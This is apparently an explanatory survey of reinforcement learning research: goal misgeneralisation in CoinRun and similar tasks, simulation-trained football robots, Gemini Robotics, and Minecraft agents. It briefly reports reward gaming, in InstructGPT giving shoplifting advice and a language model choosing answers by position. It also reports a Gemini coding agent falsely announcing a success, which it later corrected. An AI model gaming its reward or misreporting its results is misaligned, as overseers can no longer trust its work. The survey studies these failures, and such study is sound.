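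| Failure | Competent behaviour? | Score by the training reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill breaks | No | Low | Sphere agent with its view upside down |
| Specification gaming | Yes | High | Flipping the Lego block |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low | Sphere agent following the anti-expert |

These categories are harder to apply when people supply the reward. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, gave advice on shoplifting, and Shah and colleagues could not tell whether its raters would have approved. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralised; if not, it was gaming a flawed reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together. The spheres task leaves no such doubt because its rules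 penalise every wrong visit.

The right remedy depends on whether an agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model would help if the agent were incompetent, but could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively if its estimate of reward were wrong.

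### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

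The agent learned the wrong goal because its training levels, though varied, never required different behaviour for "get the coin" and "go to the end". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that share helped further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Varying the coin's position within only the last 20% of the level was enough to teach the agent to find it anywhere. When they made the coin invisible to an agent trained with the coin at the end, the agent's score hardly changed, so it had evidently been touching coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that ignored it would have.

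An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when its training data contains some evidence against it. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave no points but destroyed monsters. During training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

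### Choosing levels that expose the mistake

Adding suitable levels is easy once someone has noticed the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether a program could find such levels automatically. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible expected return and the agent's own:

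$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ is a level, and $V$ is the expected return.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so it could easily settle on this one. But in a level with the cheese elsewhere, the same policy may score 0, giving it a regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) of 1. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would keep choosing levels like this until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

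Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy close to this ideal scores close to the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the revealing levels are rare enough. The proof assumes that the reward is correct even in unusual levels, and actual training methods may not reach the ideal.

In the corner maze, ordinary training failed until about 10% of training levels had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% did. The strongest method also made edited copies of useful levels and used a solver to calculate the best possible score. It worked in all three test environments even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

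Without a solver, the results were less reliable. In one environment, the mouse used keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. It trained with many chests and few keys, then wasted time collecting unnecessary keys when the proportions changed. The regret-based program estimated the best possible score in a level from the agent's highest score there so far. When chests were rare, the agent seldom reached a high score by chance, so the estimate was unreliable. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

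No method can select a level that the generator never produces. When the generator produced no revealing levels, the regret-based methods failed too, unless their edits could create some. For the sphere-following agent, the generator would need to be able to produce misleading guides, so someone would still have to think of varying the guide's reliability.

### Which feature the agent picks up

When several features predict reward equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour mattered more than shape.

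Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so neither result is a general rule about which features most influence networks' choices.

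After the second stage of training, the agents were still attracted to features from the first, even when the second object didn't have them. If both objects were red, for example, red became more attractive and the agent learned less about the new object's shape. This resembles the primacy bias that Seth and colleagues suspected in Banyan. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Although they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order apparently has a fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and only in simple mazes.

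Another approach is to use policies that a person can inspect. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees. In a maze where the goal and the lava stayed in place, the tree showed before any test that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. The agent got stuck when either was moved. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this looks more like a broken skill than goal misgeneralisation.

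Language models can confuse cues in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by position.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the behaviour performs some task well, and they say explicitly that the network need not represent a goal or desire anything. They therefore accept much of the objection that these networks have no goals and have only learned correlations, such as the one between the guide's path and reward.

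Even by this modest definition, it can be hard to say which goal an agent has. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet its value function gave the highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The policy and the value function had learned different things, so it is misleading to attribute a single goal to the whole agent.

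Langosco and colleagues also proposed a statistical test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares whether an agent's path is explained better by the agent trying to reach some location or by it following a fixed rule with no aim. The test gave the expected answers for example paths in a small grid. The researchers did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

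Brown and Young's results may seem to support talk of goals, because their agents' choices were fairly consistent. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A's score is 2 and B's is 1, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the other pairs. But a network that adds up its responses to colours and shapes would produce equally consistent choices, so this accuracy doesn't settle the objection.

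The main findings don't depend on the word "goal". The sphere-following agent's route depended on the guide's, even while its inputs showed that it was losing points. The CoinRun agent went to the end of the level whether or not it could see a coin there, and a small change in the training levels changed this behavior. In both cases, skills that had earned reward in training carried over to situations where they no longer earned it.

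Calling something a goal also suggests that the agent will find other ways to reach it when circumstances change. The sphere-following agent provides some evidence of this, since it could follow a guide through landscapes that were bumpier and had more obstacles than those in training. The evidence from CoinRun is weaker, because a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would explain nearly everything the agent did.

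## Football robots: from simulation to hardware

Nearly all the agents described so far acted only in software, where they could fail millions of times without damaging anything. A real robot can't practise faster than real time, and it may break when it falls. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues therefore trained a network to play one-against-one football in simulation, then ran it on small humanoid robots without further training. The robots came with hand-written programs for walking, turning, kicking and getting up, so the researchers could compare learned and hand-written behaviour on the same machine.

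The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. The pitch is 5 m long and 4 m wide. Cameras around it track the ball and both robots, so the network receives their positions rather than camera images. It also receives the robot's joint angles and readings from a motion sensor in its body.

Forty times a second, the network chooses a target angle for every joint. A filter smooths these choices to protect the motors:

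$$u_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + 0.2\,a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the network's output and $u_t$ is the angle sent to the motor. If a joint starts at 0° and the network keeps outputting 10°, the first three commands are 2°, 3.6° and about 4.9°. The network computes each output in one pass without search, so its play counts as learned intuition.

### Two teachers, then a full match

In the first stage of training, two networks each learned one skill. One learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost immediately. The other learned to get up by matching target poses, which Haarnoja and colleagues based on key poses from the robot's hand-written get-up program.

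In the second stage, a single network learned the full game, with the first two as its teachers. It imitated them at first (distillation), then relied increasingly on reward. Its training maximised:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar{Q} - \lambda\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the average Q-value of the actions the agent might choose, and $D$ measures how much its action probabilities differ from the teacher's. The scoring teacher applies when the robot is upright and the get-up teacher when it is not. If $\lambda$ is 1, the agent only imitates. $\lambda$ rises towards 1 while the agent's expected return is below a set threshold and falls towards 0 once the return passes it, which leaves the agent free to improve on its teachers.

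The agent trained through self-play, against versions of itself from the first quarter of training. In simulated matches against six fixed opponents, it did slightly better than agents that had trained against those six. When Haarnoja and colleagues drew its opponents from all its earlier versions instead, training became unstable and the results were worse.

The teachers were essential. Without them, agents rewarded only for goals learned to roll to the ball and knock it into the net with a leg. When given the full set of rewards, which penalised lying on the ground, they got up and then stood still. The two skills from the first stage therefore transferred to the full match, although both were part of that match from the start.

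Altogether, the three networks trained for about two and a half years of simulated time, which took ten days of computing.

### How much people designed

The full reward was a weighted sum of eight terms:

| Reward term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight for scoring teacher | Weight for full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Scoring a goal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conceding | Penalty for letting in a goal | 0 | 1,000 |
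| Speed to ball | Moving towards the ball | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forward speed | Moving forwards | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interference | Penalty for moving towards an opponent within 1 m | 1 | 1 |
| Termination | Penalty for being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | – | 0.5 |
| Upright | Keeping the body upright | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Knee torque | Penalty for high forces on the knees | 0.01 | 0.01 |

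The get-up teacher had only one reward term, for matching the target pose.

Only the first two terms concern the score. The others guide how the robot moves, and Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the weights through an extensive search. DQN received much less human guidance, since its reward was the clipped game score.

A reward with a small weight can still be important. A robot that walks at 0.5 m/s earns 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points per step for its forward speed, or 2 points a second, while a goal earns 1,000. Yet the scoring teacher learned nothing without the reward for forward speed, probably because an agent that can't yet walk almost never scores but can earn points for speed from its first clumsy steps. The reward for moving towards the ball mattered less. Without it, the scoring teacher learned more slowly at first but ended slightly better, while the full agent ended slightly worse.

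### Preparing for the real robot

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, and a network trained in simulation can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Haarnoja and colleagues reduced the mismatch through system identification, which means adjusting a simulator to fit measurements of the real machine. They attached a known load to a motor, drove the motor back and forth at various frequencies, and recorded its angle. They then adjusted five parameters of the simulated motor, including its friction and maximum torque, until it moved much like the real one.

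They dealt with the remaining differences through domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics during training. At the start of each episode, the simulator chose new values for several properties:

- floor friction, between 0.5 and 1.0
- errors in the joint angles, up to 2.9° either way
- the position and tilt of the motion sensor, by up to 5 mm and 2°
- an extra weight on the body, up to 0.5 kg, or a seventh of the robot's own weight
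- a delay in the observations, between 10 and 50 milliseconds

The network didn't receive these values, so it had to learn movements that worked across the whole range. Too much variation could make those movements overly cautious, so the researchers varied only a few properties. The simulator also gave the robot a brief push every one to three seconds.

Agents trained without randomisation or pushes fell every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score. This is strong evidence that the combination was necessary, but Haarnoja and colleagues don't report what happened when they removed only one of the two. Transfer also failed when the network controlled the motors' current directly instead of setting target angles.

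The final network never trained on data from the real robot, so "without further training" is accurate, but its designers used trial and error with earlier versions on the hardware to adjust the rewards. Hard kicks and fast steps had broken knee gears, so the designers added the penalty for knee torque. Some agents leaned forward to walk faster, which worked in simulation but often made the real robot fall, so they added the reward for staying upright.

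### Learned and hand-written movements

Haarnoja and colleagues measured each movement in about ten trials:

| Movement | Hand-written, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed, kick from standing | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
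| Ball speed, kick with run-up | – | 2.77 m/s | – |

On the real robot, the learned policy walked 181% faster than the hand-written program, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. From a standing position, it kicked about as hard as the hand-written program. With a run-up, it kicked 34% harder. The hand-written program couldn't use a run-up because it didn't take the ball's position into account.

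The learned policy was also less reliable than the hand-written program when turning. It fell in 3 of 13 trials, while the hand-written program stayed upright in all 10 of its trials. The average speed excludes the learned policy's falls.

These hand-written programs are a fairly weak standard because they play a fixed sequence of movements without reacting to what happens, although the researchers did tune the walking and turning programs for speed. The adjustable controllers that leading teams use in RoboCup, the international robot football competition, might be a better comparison. With controllers of this type, a simulated OP3 with unrealistically powerful motors walked at 0.45 m/s and turned at 2.01 rad/s. The learned policy was still faster, but by a much smaller margin. The study therefore shows that learning beat the programs supplied with this robot, but not that it beats hand-written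 control in general. The learned way of getting up also depended partly on the hand-written program, because its teacher had trained on poses from that program.

### From the simulated pitch to the real one

To test the whole skill, Haarnoja and colleagues placed the robot face down and gave it ten seconds to get up and score. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts (70%) in simulation and 29 of 50 (58%) on the real pitch. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be due to chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time. Its individual movements differed fairly little from those in simulation, and it even walked faster.

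The hardware still caused problems. The policy was so sensitive to the battery's charge that the robot could play for only five to ten minutes at a time. The hip joints loosened with use and needed regular maintenance.

This counts as zero-shot transfer because the network had no practice on the real pitch. However, only the physics had changed, while the robot, the rules and the aim of the game were the same. Randomisation was meant to make the real physics resemble one more variation from training, so the network may have needed only to interpolate, in Jeen's sense. The study gives no evidence that the skills would carry over to another sport. The network was tested only on football, and it has inputs for one ball, one opponent and two goals. The researchers used the same method to train agents for two-against-two matches. Those agents learned to leave the ball to a closer teammate, but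 moved less nimbly.

### Behaviour nobody specified

The robot turns cautiously under the hand-written program, with its feet almost flat on the ground. Under the learned policy, it spins on the corner of one foot, a movement that Haarnoja and colleagues say would be hard to program by hand.

The robot also learned to defend. In all ten trials with a stationary opponent next to the ball, it walked to a position between the ball and its own goal before approaching the ball. When the opponent was elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. Some RoboCup teams program this kind of blocking by hand. No reward term was specifically for blocking, but the penalty for conceding gave the agent a reason to learn it. The scoring teacher had no such penalty and faced an opponent that had fallen over, so the agent probably learned to block during self-play.

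The agent's value function is consistent with this behaviour. When the opponent is close to the ball, it gives high values to positions that block a shot, and when the opponent is far away, to positions from which the robot can shoot.

The robot's steps also changed with the situation. It took an average of 30 short steps to approach an opponent with the ball, compared with 20 longer ones when the opponent was elsewhere. Human defenders use short steps to react quickly, but why the robot does so is unclear. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that it may move more slowly to stay between the ball and the goal. The penalty for moving towards a nearby opponent could also contribute.

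### Playing from the robot's own camera

The first robots depended on cameras around the pitch. Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same type of robot to use the camera in its head instead, without changing the rewards. The network receives images of only 40 by 30 pixels. It has a memory because the ball is often out of view.

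To make the simulated pictures realistic, the researchers photographed the real pitch and trained four neural radiance fields, networks that can render a scene from any viewpoint. Each had different lighting and background objects, and the ball and opponent were drawn on top. During training, the value function also received the true positions of the ball and opponent, but the policy did not, so the robot doesn't need them to play.

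The agent learned to look around for the ball and follow it with its head, although no reward term encouraged this. A probe on the network's activations could predict where the ball was even after the robot had kicked it out of view.

The team also reused recordings from earlier agents to speed up training. Recordings from an agent that was always given the ball's position helped less than recordings from agents that used the camera. The first agent didn't need to search for the ball, so its recordings contained few examples of searching.

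In simulation, the camera-based agent scored in 86% of attempts and the agent with exact positions in 82%. On the real pitch, these figures fell to 40% and 58%. Tirumala and colleagues describe the two agents as equivalent in performance and agility, but they measured agility only in simulation. The 18-point gap between the agents on the real pitch could be due to chance, because the camera-based agent had only 20 attempts there, but that agent's drop from simulation is too large to be explained this way. Changes in lighting and motion blur probably made the real pictures harder to use.

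### Robot skills in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since used simulation to train other humanoid robots to play football. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a robot that kicks a ball into a goal, guided by its own camera. Its simulated training varied the ball's weight, friction and bounce, and included slightly uneven ground even though the real field was flat. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) divides training into separate stages for movement, vision and the transfer to real hardware.

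*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) shows a limit of randomisation. The researchers ran a simulation-trained policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid, again with external cameras, and tested four skills 20 times each. On the real pitch, the ball slowed at a rate within the simulated range, but it left the robot's foot faster than expected. The likely reason is that a real ball squashes when kicked. The simulated ball was rigid, and varying its properties can't correct for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

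DeepMind's more recent Gemini Robotics models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Unlike the football network, Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, learned partly from human demonstrations. Its training combined simulation with video examples and recordings of people operating robots remotely, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

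They also aim at a different kind of transfer, from one robot body to another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could use movements learned on one robot to control another without special training for the new body. Parada (2026) reports that a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot, usually with fewer than 200 examples, which is closer to fine-tuning than to zero-shot transfer. The main model can make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf, but Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

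Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. The Chinese technology article *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. Compared with an earlier model, its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The tasks evidently still differ a lot in difficulty.

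In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second Gemini model tracked the overall job. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the task took. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell how reliable the robot would be over a full working day.

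## Minecraft played by three kinds of agent

The football robots learned in a simulator that people had built and adjusted to match the hardware. An agent can also learn its own simulator, called a world model, and practise inside it. Google DeepMind has tried this in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, dig up materials and turn them into tools. In October 2026, some of its researchers instead had a language model write programs to control the game's players.

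For several years, the standard Minecraft challenge for AI was to obtain a diamond. A player has to cut wood, make planks and a crafting table, and build a wooden pickaxe to dig stone. A stone pickaxe can then dig iron ore, and a furnace turns the ore into iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

### How DreamerV3 practises inside its own model

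*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent with three neural networks: a world model, a policy called the actor, and a value function called the critic.

The world model compresses each observation into a short code. From this code, the agent's action and a running summary of what has happened so far, it predicts the code for the next observation. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. During training, the model has to reconstruct the original picture from the code, so the code can't leave out much of what is on the screen. MuZero's model did not have to reconstruct observations. In tests on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance came mainly from learning to reconstruct observations, not from learning to predict rewards and values.

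Because the model can predict the next code without running the game, the agent can practise without playing. Practice starts from a moment in the agent's recorded experience. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and this continues for 15 actions. In simplified form, the estimated return is:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{14} r_{15} + \gamma^{15} v_{16}$$

The $r$ terms are predicted rewards, $v_{16}$ is the critic's value for the last predicted situation, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.997. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 at the tenth step and $v_{16}$ is 2. The return is 0.973 + (0.956 × 2) = 2.885. If the critic's value for the first situation was 2.5, the return is higher than the critic predicted, and training makes the actor more likely to choose the same first action in that situation again.

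When DreamerV3 plays the real game, the actor chooses each action without looking ahead, so its play counts as learned intuition. MuZero also used its model during play, to search before each move.

Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so fifteen actions cover less than a second. The critic has to estimate all the rewards that come later, and the discount limits how far ahead its estimates are useful. A reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its value, and one several minutes away counts for almost nothing. DreamerV3 therefore needed rewards along the way to the diamond.

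### Fixed settings for more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues wanted a method that people could apply to a new task without retuning it. As with the Atari games, the main obstacle was that rewards and observations come on very different scales. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91, so a thousandfold difference becomes a tenfold one. DreamerV3 also divides large returns by their typical range but leaves small ones unchanged. Scaling up small returns would magnify random errors in tasks where rewards are rare, and the agent might stop exploring too soon.

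The researchers tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and the DeepMind Lab tasks that IMPALA had learned. It beat PPO in every group of tasks and matched or beat most of the specialised methods. In DeepMind Lab, it did better after 100 million frames than IMPALA had after a billion.

Some settings differed between tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that training per step of play varied 32-fold between groups of tasks, and that the network was much smaller for the simulated robots. These choices mostly trade computing time against the amount of practice needed, so they are less of a problem than retuning the algorithm would be.

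Luo, Li and colleagues point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that DreamerV3 learned a separate model and policy for each task, so only the method carried over from one task to another, as with DQN. Minecraft is good evidence that the method is general. The team used the default settings there, and Hafner told Scientific American (*This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*) that they had built the algorithm without the diamond challenge in mind.

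### The diamond result and what people supplied

DreamerV3 never saw a human play Minecraft, but Hafner and colleagues gave it considerable help by rewarding it for steps along the route that human players take. In each episode, it earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It also earned 0.01 points for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 points for each heart it lost.

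The researchers also changed the controls. Breaking a block normally means holding down a mouse button for up to 400 steps. An agent that picks at random from 25 actions would do this by chance about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ attempts, so they made blocks break within a few steps. The agent could also craft an item with a single action instead of moving objects around a menu with the mouse. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image, along with its inventory, health and hunger as numbers.

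DreamerV3 was trained from scratch ten times, and each time it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Those steps equal about 1,400 hours of play at normal speed, but they took only nine days on one graphics processor because 64 copies of the game ran at once. None of the other agents that Hafner and colleagues trained under the same conditions, including IMPALA and PPO, found a diamond.

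Finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding one reliably. An episode lasts at most 30 minutes, so each run had at least 2,700 chances to find one. According to the 2023 version, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Its average return was 9.1, so it usually reached about nine of the 12 milestones. The average return was 7.1 for IMPALA and 5.1 for PPO.

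### Dreamer 4: learning from recorded play

A robot that learned as DreamerV3 did would spend weeks falling over and bumping into things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play Minecraft at all. It learned from 2,541 hours of play by people whom OpenAI had paid to record their screens, keyboards and mice. Its training had three stages:

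1. The world model learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate what the players did in 20 tasks, such as mining a log, and to predict when a task had succeeded.
3. The agent practised these tasks inside the world model, with the network's own predictions of success as the reward.

In the third stage, if the model wrongly predicts that an action leads to success, the agent can learn to exploit the mistake. Dreamer 4's training penalises the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation, which helps keep it to actions that people might take.

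The model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. But when a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked. In the best earlier Minecraft model, only five worked, and large structures that the player had never built tended to appear.

The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of up to an hour. Each began in a new world with an empty inventory. As with the football robots, the agent had to use skills from simulated practice without further training. The results also show how much each part of the training contributed:

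| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same without tasks or a list of steps | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Practice inside the model raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, too large a difference to be chance. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is weaker evidence, since 0.7% is only seven episodes.

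Learning to predict video helped even before this practice began. An agent that started from the world model did much better at imitation than one that started from scratch. Part of the gain may come from extra data, because the world model was trained on all the recordings, while the agent that started from scratch was trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks. The agent that started from the world model also did better than one built on Gemma 3, which was trained on far more data, though not on Minecraft recordings in particular.

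The list of steps was just as important. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out each step, but during the test it followed 25 instructions that the researchers had written in advance, starting with ten logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. An agent that imitated people but had no tasks or list to follow almost never made an iron pickaxe.

### How much video needs action labels

Most video on the internet has no record of which keys the player pressed. To find out how many recorded actions a world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained models on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. They measured how closely the predicted frames matched real ones, on a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, about 4% of the total, the model reached 85% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 100%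 on a measure of visual structure. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

The model's knowledge of actions also carried over to unfamiliar places. Minecraft has two dimensions besides its ordinary landscape: the Nether, which is full of lava, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. A model trained on players' actions only in the ordinary landscape still reached 76% and 80% in the other two. However, its training included unlabelled video of both, and in an earlier experiment a model trained without any video of the Nether did poorly there.

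These results concern the accuracy of the world model's predictions. The agent that found diamonds had action labels for all its recordings, so no one has yet shown that an agent could do as well with action labels for only 100 hours.

### Four agents that write their own programs

When DreamerV3 found diamonds, the computer scientist Jeff Clune told Scientific American that a bigger target for AI was the Ender Dragon, the monster players traditionally have to kill to finish the game. The dragon lives in the End, which players can reach only through a portal they activate with Eyes of Ender. They make these from materials they get from monsters, some of which live in the Nether.

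In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave this goal to four copies of a coding agent based on Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon. The agents had one paragraph of instructions about the game, which set the goal and let them decide how to share the work. They also had more general instructions to check their results, build reusable tools and record what they learned.

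Each agent controlled its player by writing short JavaScript programs that used an open-source library called Mineflayer. It did not see the game or press any keys. A program might make the player walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore nearby. When the program finished, the agent read a text report of the player's position, health and inventory, along with any errors, and wrote another program. Half the programs ran for 33.5 seconds or less.

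The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then they had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The model's input and output text would have cost about $520 at Google's introductory list price, or twice that at the standard price. Two hobby projects also reported killing the dragon in 2026, but one gave its agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and the other used a world chosen in advance.

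### Procedures instead of habits

Gemini's weights stayed fixed during the run, so the agents stored what they learned in notes and reusable code. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. Another function, which stopped old code from running past its time limit, appeared in 1,519.

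A skill written as a Minecraft program has explicit steps, so another agent can check, correct or reuse it immediately. DreamerV3's ability to find iron, by contrast, is spread over about 200 million weights, and nobody can read it there or copy it by itself into another agent.

The search for the portal is a good example. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, the underground structure that contains the portal. An agent called janesick threw two eyes from different places, recorded their paths every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed:

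$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

Here $P$ is the place of each throw, $u$ is the direction of flight and $t$ is the distance to the crossing point. The first eye started at (17.5, −164.5) on the map and flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). Its line crossed the second eye's line after 1,280 blocks, at about (432, −1,376). The portal room was only 43 blocks from that point. DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4 could at best have learned to follow the eyes, while janesick could apply geometry that Gemini had already learned.

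Written programs also fail in situations their author did not think of. About 22% of the programs ended in an error. One reported a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected the message two minutes later. The agents were also slow to react. Each had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading, thinking and writing, which may help explain why monsters caused most of the deaths.

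Killing the dragon took nearly 14 hours, partly because crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring its health. The agents recognised the problem only about 21 hours into the run. They then climbed stacks of dirt and destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. Advice for human players usually covers the crystals, so Gemini had very probably seen this information in training, but that was evidently not enough for the agents to use it at the right time.

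Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so the agents' success rate is unknown. They also didn't test agents without shared notes or reusable code, which would have shown how much these helped.

### Why the results don't fit on one scale

Killing the dragon normally takes much longer than finding a diamond, and the Gemini agents had diamonds within two hours. But the three systems faced such different versions of the game that this does not make the Gemini agents better at what the other two were trying to do:

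| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | Gemini 4 Argon agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Small picture, plus inventory and health as numbers | Picture of 640 by 360 pixels | Text |
| Output | 25 actions, including one-step crafting | Keyboard and mouse | Programs |
| Source of knowledge | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play | Gemini's earlier training, notes and code |
| Goal | 12 rewarded items, ending with a diamond | A diamond, by way of 25 written steps | Kill the dragon |
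| Help from game settings | Blocks break faster | None of these changes | Easy difficulty |
| Limit | 30 minutes or death | 60 minutes | No fixed limit, and players return after dying |
| Result | Diamond in 0.4% of episodes | Diamond in 0.7% of episodes | Dragon killed in the one run |

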